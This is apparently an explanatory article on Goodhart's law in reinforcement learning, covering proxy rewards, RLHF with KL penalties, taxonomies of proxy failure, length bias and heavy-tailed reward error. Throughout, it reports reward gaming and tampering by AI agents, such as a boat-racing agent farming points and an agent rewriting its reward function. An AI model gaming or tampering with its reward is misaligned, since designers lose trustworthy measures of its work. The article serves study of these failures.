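# Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning: proxy rewards, tampering and engagement

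## What Goodhart's law says, and how a reward comes to be a proxy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist and former chief adviser to the Bank of England, originally made the point about monetary policy. It also applies quite strongly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers can seldom write down what they want, called the true objective, so they write or learn a proxy reward that they can compute, and training optimizes the proxy.

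### A remark about money

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many adopted a target for the money supply instead. Each country picked the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of adding up cash and deposits) that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart describes this in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a blog on central banking reposted without giving its source.

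The breakdown had other causes too, since the oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wild swings in interest rates would have upset most economic relationships. But Goodhart was struck that it looked worst for whichever monetary aggregate a country had chosen as its target. He told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity" "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) dates the conference to July 1975 and traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, which the bank published the following year.

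Goodhart says he intended a humorous, throwaway line, with no deeper analysis behind it. The evidence came from a handful of countries over a few turbulent years. Some of the disappointment would have come even if nobody had reacted to the targets, because whoever picks the monetary aggregate with the best past fit also picks the one whose fit owed most to luck. But there was also a plausible mechanism. Goodhart links his remark to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy fail under the new one. For example, financial institutions can readily devise new types of asset, according to an encyclopaedia quoted in McIntyre (2000), and money can then move into forms that the target leaves out. Goodhart adds that authorities who have announced a target want to show success, and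 may look away when the firms they regulate manipulate the figures.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did, as Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" under observation. Campbell goes further than Goodhart by claiming that the process being measured can also get worse. When a central bank's correlation collapses, the bank loses a useful indicator, but a school that drills its pupils for a test may make its teaching worse as well as making the test unreliable as evidence.

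The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes not from Goodhart but from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less and less between students as it becomes the expected result. Strathern credited the generalisation to Hoskin, whose *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996) opened with the statement, under the name of Goodhart's law, that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

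Strathern's slogan is easier to remember than Goodhart's original, but it leaves out the matter of degree. Goodhart wrote of a tendency, and of pressure, which can vary in strength. Strathern's sentence reads as if a measure were sound until somebody adopts it and worthless afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can break a proxy's link with the goal, and they tie the importance of the effect to the amount of optimisation directed at the proxy. That amount matters especially for a machine that can search through millions of behaviours.

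### Where the reward comes from

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step the environment is in some state, such as a position on a game board. The agent takes an action, the state changes, and the agent receives an observation together with a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses: a mapping from what it has seen and done so far to a probability for each possible next action. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

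return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return, which doesn't include anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward.

This causes little trouble in a board game, since winning is the point and a program can check who won. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from the fact that most useful work, such as answering emails or running a business, comes with no score, and the person who wants it done often has only an implicit sense of what doing it well involves. Researchers can still write a formula, such as the BLEU score for machine translation, which compares a translation with human reference versions. Image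 generation has similar automatic measures. The paper describes these measures as poor proxies for actual performance that produce degenerate solutions when a system optimises them directly.

The alternative is to learn the reward from people. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption makes the approach attractive. For example, someone who could never write a good novel can still say which of two drafts is better.

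### Training on comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of fitting language models to human preferences, collects judgements of just this kind. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r that predicts the choices. The usual assumption, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

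P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The resulting reward model is a proxy, partly because it has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike any that raters compared. It also picks up the raters' habits. If they tended to prefer confident prose and tidy formatting, the model rewards both whether or not the answer is right. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, find the same structural weakness in two newer sources of reward. One is a second AI model that judges the answers, which is cheaper than paying people but passes its blind spots into the reward.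 The other is a program that checks the output, by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. Such checks are objective but narrow, so a guess that happens to be right gets the same reward as a proof.

Once there is a reward model, training changes the language model to score higher on it, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. The economist Joshua Gans gives the standard form of the problem in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). Write π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one. Training seeks the π that maximises

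average reward under π − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a single prompt with possible outputs z it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(z) ln(π(z) / π₀(z))

The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs the trained policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. It is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and is zero when training has changed nothing. If the starting policy gave some answer one time in fifty and the trained policy gives it every time, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, whether or not its answers have improved.

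The constant λ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A smaller λ lets the policy move further away and optimise the score harder.

### Gaming and tampering

"Reward hacking" covers two different ways an agent can collect reward that its designers did not mean to give. In one of them, reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without interfering with how reward is measured. The standard example is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in 2016. The designers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to collect points without finishing. The game was working properly, but its score was a poor measure of racing.

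Learned rewards can be gamed too. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score plummeted. Freezing matters because, without new human feedback, nobody can correct a loophole after the agent finds it. In other experiments, on Atari games, simple grid worlds and simulated robot control, agents learned well from learned rewards, so gaming is a risk of the method but not its usual outcome.

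Reward tampering changes the measuring process itself: the code that computes the reward, the observations that feed it, or the human feedback that trains it. Leike and colleagues illustrate it with Super Mario World, a console game with a flaw that lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game. In theory an agent could use it to write itself a higher score. No agent had done so, and in 2018 they called the existing examples of tampering somewhat contrived. (Evidence from later models comes further on.)

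Some writers, including Wang and colleagues, treat reward gaming and reward tampering as near-synonyms, but the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. A more accurate reward model would in principle end gaming. It would not stop an agent that can overwrite the model's output. The defence against that is to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback.

### A useful proxy pushed too far

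Gans gives a small example of how a proxy can be a good guide and a bad target at the same time. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt: a good one, a mediocre one and a rare "hack". Before any optimisation, it gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with a spurious feature that the hack has in abundance, and scores the answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

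This is a fairly good proxy on ordinary output, because the good answer outscores the mediocre one and the hack is rare. The correlation between score and quality is about 0.88. Average true quality at the start is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

The policy that solves the training problem has the starting probabilities, each multiplied by e^(r/λ) and then rescaled so that they sum to one. Gans works out the cases of no optimisation and unlimited optimisation. The other rows come from applying his formula to amounts of optimisation in between.

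| λ | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Hack | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 0.917 | 0.017 | 0.066 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
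| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

True quality first rises to about 0.862, then falls to 0.4, far below where it began. The good answer's proxy score is 0.14 higher than the mediocre one's, while the hack's is only 0.02 higher than the good one's. At λ = 0.1, the first gap multiplies the odds of good against mediocre by about four. The second multiplies the odds of the hack against the good answer by only 1.2, which has little effect because the hack is so rare. Weak optimization therefore removes mediocre answers, as the designers hoped. By λ = 0.01 no mediocre answers are left, and the proxy reward can rise further only by turning good answers into hacks. At λ = 0.005 the factor favouring the hack has grown to 55, more than enough to overcome its starting odds of about one to 25.

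Gans chose these numbers to illustrate a point, so they are not evidence of how often real reward models have such a flaw. Lowering the hack's score only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61, makes unlimited optimisation end on the good answer every time, with a true quality of 0.9. Gans also proves that when the reward model matches true quality exactly, this kind of training never lowers average quality, however small λ becomes. The harm therefore depends on the answers at the very top of the proxy's ranking, which the starting policy almost never produces and raters have had little chance to compare.

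A designer who could see the true-quality column would stop near λ = 0.035, but designers normally see only the proxy column, which rises in every row. They therefore need to know when and why optimizing a useful proxy stops helping.

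## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

In Gans's example, the proxy fails because of one rare answer at the top of its ranking, but proxies can also fail in other ways. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant turned them into simple models the following year. Telling them apart is useful because a remedy for one can be useless against another.

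The models start with a regulator (whoever does the optimising) who cares about a goal G, the true reward, but can only observe a metric M, the proxy reward. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold and keeps only the states of the world where M is above it. A higher threshold means more optimisation pressure. Choosing among states in this way, without changing how they come about, is selection, and it is enough to produce the regressional and extremal variants. The causal variant requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and the adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals.

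### Regressional: selecting noise along with quality

Selecting on a proxy selects for the true reward and for anything else that raises the proxy. In the basic model, the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, so the top scorers tend to have both a high true reward and noise in their favour. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary of the taxonomy, illustrates this with basketball. Height helps a player, but the best player was only 6′3″ (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The same thing happens when a system writes a hundred answers and the one scored highest by a reward model with random errors is selected.

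If the true reward and the noise both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero, the size of the effect is

E[true | proxy] = proxy × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

The left side is the average true reward of options with a given proxy score. For example, if the true reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, a proxy score of 4 predicts a true reward of 4 × 1/2 = 2. Someone who assumed the true reward equalled the score would expect twice what they got on average. With a better proxy, whose noise has a variance of only 0.25, the same score predicts 4 × 1/1.25 = 3.2.

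The fraction is always positive and doesn't depend on the score. Even with a noise variance of 9, a score of 4 predicts a true reward of 0.4 and a score of 8 predicts 0.8, so pushing the proxy higher still helps a little on average. Regressional error of this kind therefore makes the true reward rise less than the proxy, but never makes it fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that roughly the same formula holds if the noise isn't normal but stays within narrow bounds. The paper concludes that if the true reward falls while the proxy rises, either the noise breaks these assumptions, as heavy-tailed error can, or another variant of Goodhart's law is the cause.

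Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this variant is unavoidable while the metric is inexact. But the highest-scoring option is still the best bet, so the designer only needs to discount its score. The designer can estimate how good that option really is with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. Machine learning researchers hold back test data for much the same reason.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the proxy worked

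People observe the link between a proxy and a goal under ordinary conditions, but hard optimisation can lead to extreme conditions where the link may not hold. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), would have struggled to play at all. He grew to that height because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

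Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two. In model insufficiency, the designer fits too simple a rule, often because the data cover too narrow a range. Suppose the true reward from some feature x is x − 0.01x², and the data run only from 0 to 5. At x = 5 the squared term subtracts only 0.25, so a designer could reasonably ignore it and use x as the proxy. An optimiser then pushes x as high as it can. The true reward peaks at 25 when x is 50, returns to zero when x is 100 and is negative after that, while the proxy keeps rising. A reward model fitted to ordinary answers is in much the same position once a policy learns to write strange ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual decline in their experiments to this variant.

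The other subtype is a change of regime, where the rule holds over the observed range but a different rule applies beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so readings near the top of its scale correspond to more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest.

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal offers little protection. In Garrabrant's illustration, the two follow correlated bell curves, but no point can lie beyond a certain distance from the centre. With a correlation of 0.8, standard deviations of 1 and a limit of 5, the limit removes only about one point in 5,000, so a sample of ordinary size would hardly show it. When the proxy is 3, the goal averages about 2.4. But when the proxy is 4.9, the goal cannot exceed 1, and when the proxy reaches its maximum of 5, the goal must be zero. A fixed budget can have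 a similar effect, because resources used to push the proxy to its maximum are no longer available for the goal.

The remedy is to optimise less hard, or at least to stay within the range where the proxy has worked so far. One way to do this is the KL penalty. Another is quantilisation, which picks at random from a top slice of the options (the best 5%, say) instead of taking the highest scorer. Both methods give up any real gains outside that range. Designers can also extend the range the proxy covers by collecting new human judgements of the optimised policy's outputs.

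### Causal: raising the proxy by the wrong route

MIRI's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that height correlates with skill at basketball, and takes up basketball. Practice will improve their skill but won't make them taller. A proxy may correlate with a goal because the goal causes the proxy, or because something else causes both. In either case, raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal.

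Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions of this sort, one of which acts on a shared cause. If general test-taking skill affects pupils' marks on two tests, each mark helps to predict the other. When a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, pupils differ less in that skill, so their marks on one test become a weaker guide to their marks on the other, even though both sets of marks may well have gone up. The outcome need not be worse, but further selection on the metric achieves less.

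In another form, the regulator acts on an intermediary, a step in the chain from the goal to the metric. For example, illness causes fever, which raises the reading on a thermometer. A drug that only lowers fever will improve the reading without curing the illness. The last form is metric manipulation, in which the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who rewrites the grades.

This can happen even when someone correctly understood how the system worked beforehand. A planner might have an accurate model of wind speeds and still make it obsolete by building so many windmills that they change the wind.

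*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) gives an example from machine learning. It attributes reward hacking in systems that generate and score reasoning to features that influence both the reasoning and the score, so that some reasoning scores highly for spurious reasons. The method corrects for these features statistically, without retraining the reward model or modifying the policy. But by Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the causal variant requires an intervention. If the system merely selects among outputs, an overlooked shared cause only worsens regressional or extremal error. Reinforcement learning is closer to an intervention, because training changes how the policy produces its outputs.

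The general remedy is to check, before acting on a proxy, that raising it in the planned way also raises the goal. Choosing among existing options instead of raising the proxy avoids the problem, but this is often impossible.

### Adversarial: other people learn the metric

Once other agents know that a regulator rewards or selects on a metric, they have a reason to make high values of it coincide with what they want. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height.

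Manheim and Garrabrant use the term adversarial misalignment for the case where the regulator offers no incentive and the other party, the agent, already has its own goal. They consider it the closest of their cases to Campbell's law. In their model, the regulator's metric is its goal G plus an error X, and the agent favours states where its own goal multiplied by X is large. If X averages zero, this product has no correlation with the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator keeps the states with a high G + X, which tend to have a high X, and among those the product correlates positively with the agent's goal, so the regulator's selection helps the agent.

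In a cobra effect, by contrast, the regulator creates the problem by offering an incentive. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the country ended up with more cobras. Manheim and Garrabrant call the history "supposed", so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence. They call breeding snakes a normal cobra effect, because the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had overlooked. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent selects hard on the metric without changing its causes, which makes regressional or extremal error worse.

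Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, analyse prediction models that people try to fool. For instance, a lender might train a model on honest records, and applicants might then start altering their figures. Suppose the model multiplies each input by a slope b and adds up the results. If altering an input by m lowers an applicant's payoff by m²/2, and each extra point of prediction raises it by 1, the best alteration is m = b. Each alteration then inflates the prediction by b². With slopes of 2 and 1, the total inflation is 4 + 1 = 5, and halving both slopes cuts it to 1.25.

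In general, with quadratic costs like these, Hennessy and Goodhart find that the bias is proportional to the sum of the squared slopes. This gives an economic reason for ridge regression, a standard technique that penalises that sum. Standard cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out parts of the training data, works well against regressional error, but they show that it fails to detect this bias because the held-out records are honest too.

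Their remedy is to judge each candidate model on the data as people would alter them in response to that model. They prove that this method withstands manipulation if the designer knows how much money or effort manipulation takes, which is a demanding assumption. Regulators can also keep a metric secret, randomise it, use several at once, or settle the details only after people have acted. Secrecy is unlikely to last against someone clever enough to work out the metric.

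### Answer length as a sign of quality

Real proxies can fail in several of these ways together. Longer answers often contain more information, so raters tend to prefer them, and a reward model learns to favour length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from longer answers. On WebGPT, a set of questions and long answers with human preference labels, training increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 53% for technical questions from StackExchange, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

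They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models used in place of human judges picked the resulting WebGPT answers over the original policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from the policy trained on the learned reward.

The judges' preferences did not depend only on length. The longest of eight answers from the original policy won just 48% of the time, even though these answers were longer on average (141 tokens) than the length-trained policy's (118). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the length-trained policy had to become more descriptive to write more. When trained without the penalty, it won 53% of the time.

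All four variants can play a part when a proxy favours long answers. The regressional variant arises because some long answers are merely wordy, so selecting for length also selects for wordiness. Gao and colleagues describe the extremal case, in which longer is always better in the training data but not beyond it, and report seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable. They also describe a causal case, in which informativeness causes both length and quality, so a policy can raise its score without improving quality by adding words that carry no information. The adversarial variant would occur if a developer who knew that a leaderboard favoured long answers trained a model to ramble. This opportunity exists in practice. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites earlier work in which controlling for length raised the agreement between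 AlpacaEval, an automatic evaluation, and the LMSYS Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Discouraging length in the reward can keep answers from growing longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. With a reward rescaled to account for length, the average ended at 1,178 tokens, and the model's benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

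In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that subtracted a penalty for every token. Its answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the confidence it expressed rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely explanation is that hedging takes words and the reward model already favoured confident answers.

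This result comes from one small model trained against one reward model, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Still, a chat benchmark like the one used for Qwen3-8B could easily miss such a loss. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an evaluator cannot use scores on a fixed collection of answers to tell a real fix from one that moves the optimisation pressure to another flaw, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every answer. The designer has to examine what the retrained policy writes and track several features at once.

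### Disputes over the taxonomy

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. Height was an imperfect measure of basketball ability before coaches selected on it, and is no worse afterwards. The formula for normal variables supports this, since the expected true reward is the same fraction of the proxy at a score of 4 as at a score of 1.

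The objection is awkward for Manheim and Garrabrant, who define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. They could reply that the correlation does drop, with equal variances, from 0.71 across all options to about 0.30 among the top 1% by proxy score. However, this drop comes entirely from looking at a narrower range of scores, and a designer who uses the formula can still predict the average true reward as well as before. The post mentions the effect, doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind, and would prefer to reserve the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

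The objection looks right as a reading of Goodhart. He had in mind a relationship that breaks down under pressure, and his later work with Hennessy is about people who manipulate a model's inputs. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what the original writers discussed. The regressional variant is still worth keeping in the list for a practical reason: designers can use it to estimate how much disappointment to expect when nothing else has gone wrong.

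The same post criticises the "adversarial" category as too broad, because it would cover both executives who inflate reported earnings to get a bonus and a machine that corrupts its own reward signal. The author came to accept the category but wanted it subdivided. The post also describes an agent that learned to walk out of bounds because ending the run with zero reward was better than a long run of mostly negative rewards. It is hard to say which variant this is.

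Manheim replied that he and Garrabrant had acknowledged that this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He pointed to a later paper in which he argued that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If that is correct, "adversarial" describes who sets off a failure, while the other three variants describe how it happens.

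Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* rebuilds the typology from the designer's beliefs about cause and effect. The designer may be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), the form of those effects (function), or the role of chance (randomness). The causal variant is then an error of structure, the extremal variant is an error of function, and the adversarial variant is a case where the world has changed between learning and acting.

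This scheme is tidier, but it excludes some cases that Manheim and Garrabrant count as failures. Mateusz holds that someone who understood all the relevant causes would always choose the best action, so every Goodhart failure comes from ignorance or limited computation. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a fully informed regulator knowingly makes a metric less reliable by using it.

### Where reward gaming and tampering fit

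Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind proposed another classification in 2019. They traced a reward from the designers' wishes to the agent's eventual behaviour and matched the problems at each step with Garrabrant's variants.

| Step | Typical problem | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| From the designers' wishes to the best reward function of a chosen kind | That kind of function cannot express the wishes exactly | Regressional |
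| From the best function to the one the designers write | Specification gaming, harmful side effects | Extremal |
| From the written function to working software | Tampering | Causal |
| From the software to the agent's behaviour | Lack of robustness, such as unsafe exploration | None |

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies another's homework to get a good mark. Krakovna and Kumar put the boat-racing agent here, as a change of regime. An agent that breaks a vase because its reward ignores vases is a case of model insufficiency. In their example of tampering, an agent in a simple game should deliver diamonds, but changes the reward function so that rocks count instead.

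In this classification, reward gaming and reward tampering arise at different steps, which explains the distinction between them. Krakovna and Kumar were less sure how to separate the regressional and extremal variants, because a poorly chosen function can also be wrong in systematic ways. They also couldn't assign the adversarial variant to a single step, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any of them.

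They also don't discuss a difference over tampering. Manheim and Garrabrant class metric manipulation as causal when the regulator does it, but as adversarial when a teacher working under someone else's incentives changes the grades. By that rule, an agent that rewrites its own reward function produces a cobra effect. Gao and colleagues also use "adversarial" for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, and they judged their own 2022 models too weak to do this.

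The label depends on whether one sees the trained agent as the designers' instrument or as a separate party with its own aims. If the agent is a separate party, the designers should expect it to look for ways around whatever protects the reward function.

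## When more optimisation helps, stops helping or harms

Optimising a proxy harder can raise the true reward, leave it unchanged or lower it. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that the proxy is the true reward plus an error, and that the designer keeps only the top fraction α of options by proxy reward. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study how the correlation between the proxy and the true reward within that group changes as α shrinks. They call it the weak Goodhart's law when the correlation falls to zero, making further optimisation useless, and the strong law when it turns negative, making further optimisation harmful. The outcome depends mostly on the error's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

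### How rare large errors are

For example, suppose half the options have a true reward of 1 and half have 0, and the error is independent of the true reward. This table gives the average true reward of the options that score above a threshold, for three error distributions with different tails.

| Error | No selection | Proxy above 2 | Above 4 | Above 10 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
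| Exponential (mean 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Power law (chance of exceeding x is 1/x²) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

To pass a threshold of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error above 10, while an option worth 1 needs an error above only 9. If errors follow a bell curve, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so almost everything that passes is good. Under an exponential distribution, the good option is about 2.7 times as likely to pass, whatever the threshold. Under the power law, that ratio is only 1.23 at a threshold of 10 and 1.02 at 100, so which options pass a high threshold depends almost entirely on their errors and very little on their true reward.

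Under the power law, a higher proxy reward is also weak evidence of lower true value among options that pass the threshold of 10. Errors above x average 2x, so passing options worth 0 have an average proxy reward of 20. Options worth 1 need an error above only 9 to pass, so they average 2 × 9 + 1 = 19.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. As selection gets stricter, the average true reward climbs to a plateau if the error is exponential. If the error follows a power law, the average climbs and then falls back to what it was without any selection. When the true reward has a power-law tail too, the result depends on which tail is thicker. If the error has the thinner tail, the proxy becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter, so heavy-tailed error does no harm when excellent options are more common than huge mistakes.

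They also offer a rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors, which is to keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all options. With ρ at 0.9, that means keeping about half of them. Keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule is far too cautious in some of their own cases. In one, where both quantities had power-law tails, following the rule would have meant stopping at one option in 256, but harm began only at about one in four million.

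### When the error depends on the true reward

These results assume that a good option and a bad one are equally likely to get a large error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and adds a benign case, in which the correlation among top scorers falls to zero but the true reward still rises towards its maximum. This happens with the bell curves of the regressional variant.

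The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law weak if the true reward stays below its maximum, and strong only if it falls to its minimum. By that standard, the power-law row of the table is weak, because the true reward returns to its starting average of 0.5 rather than falling to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms are more useful for deciding when to stop optimising, because they distinguish wasted effort from damage.

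Dependence makes little difference when the true reward and the error jointly follow a bell curve. If their variances are a and b and their covariance is c, the average true reward above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive fraction. But the fraction is positive whenever the proxy initially correlates positively with the true reward, so a useful proxy of this kind never becomes harmful.

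The result is very different in their second example, where the true reward follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and large errors occur mostly where the true reward is small. Selecting on the proxy then drives the true reward towards zero, its minimum. The true reward falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², options scoring above 10 have an average true reward of about 1/100. With a lighter tail of 1/x⁴, the average is about 1/10,000. A large error is rarer under the lighter tail, and in this construction rarer errors go with worse options. The example depends heavily on that construction, but it shows that lighter-tailed error is not always safer.

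The average true reward can also fall without limit as selection on the proxy gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward. The error has a thicker tail where the true reward is worse, and a designer who checked only the error's average and variance would miss this.

Feedback between a system and its users could plausibly produce errors of this sort. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender and a user whose stated preference drifts towards whatever the user has already seen, and assumed that the designers underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. But the algorithm that scored best on the measure produced a satisfaction of only 986, while the best available algorithm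 produced 56,539. They call this suggestive rather than compelling evidence, which is fair for a toy model that recommends one number to one user.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot prevent

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the KL penalty in RLHF can fail completely as a safeguard when the proxy reward's error is heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

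Take the power law again, so that the chance of an error above 10,000 is one in 10⁸. Training raises this chance to one in 1,000 and makes all other outputs very slightly less likely. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The KL divergence is

0.001 × ln(0.001 / 10⁻⁸) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / (1 − 10⁻⁸)) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats

This distance is tiny because the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time. More extreme errors can produce the same gain with an even smaller distance. If training makes errors above one million more common, so that they occur with probability 1 in 100,000, the proxy again gains at least 10, but the distance is only 0.00015 nats. If the error were instead exponential with a mean of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a distance of at least 7.6 nats.

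Kwa and colleagues show that when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. Their proof covers language models, where each step adds a token and the reward depends only on the finished text. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting one can gain little true reward. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though they show only that the trained model may be no better than the starting model. A light tail on the proxy's error prevents this outcome, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small gain in proxy reward.

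They also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, even with an imperfect proxy, if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit.

The negative theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow, so the true reward could grow too. They worry more about developers who adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the reward is large, a policy can make its rare hacks more extreme and keep the divergence at the target by making its ordinary answers somewhat worse.

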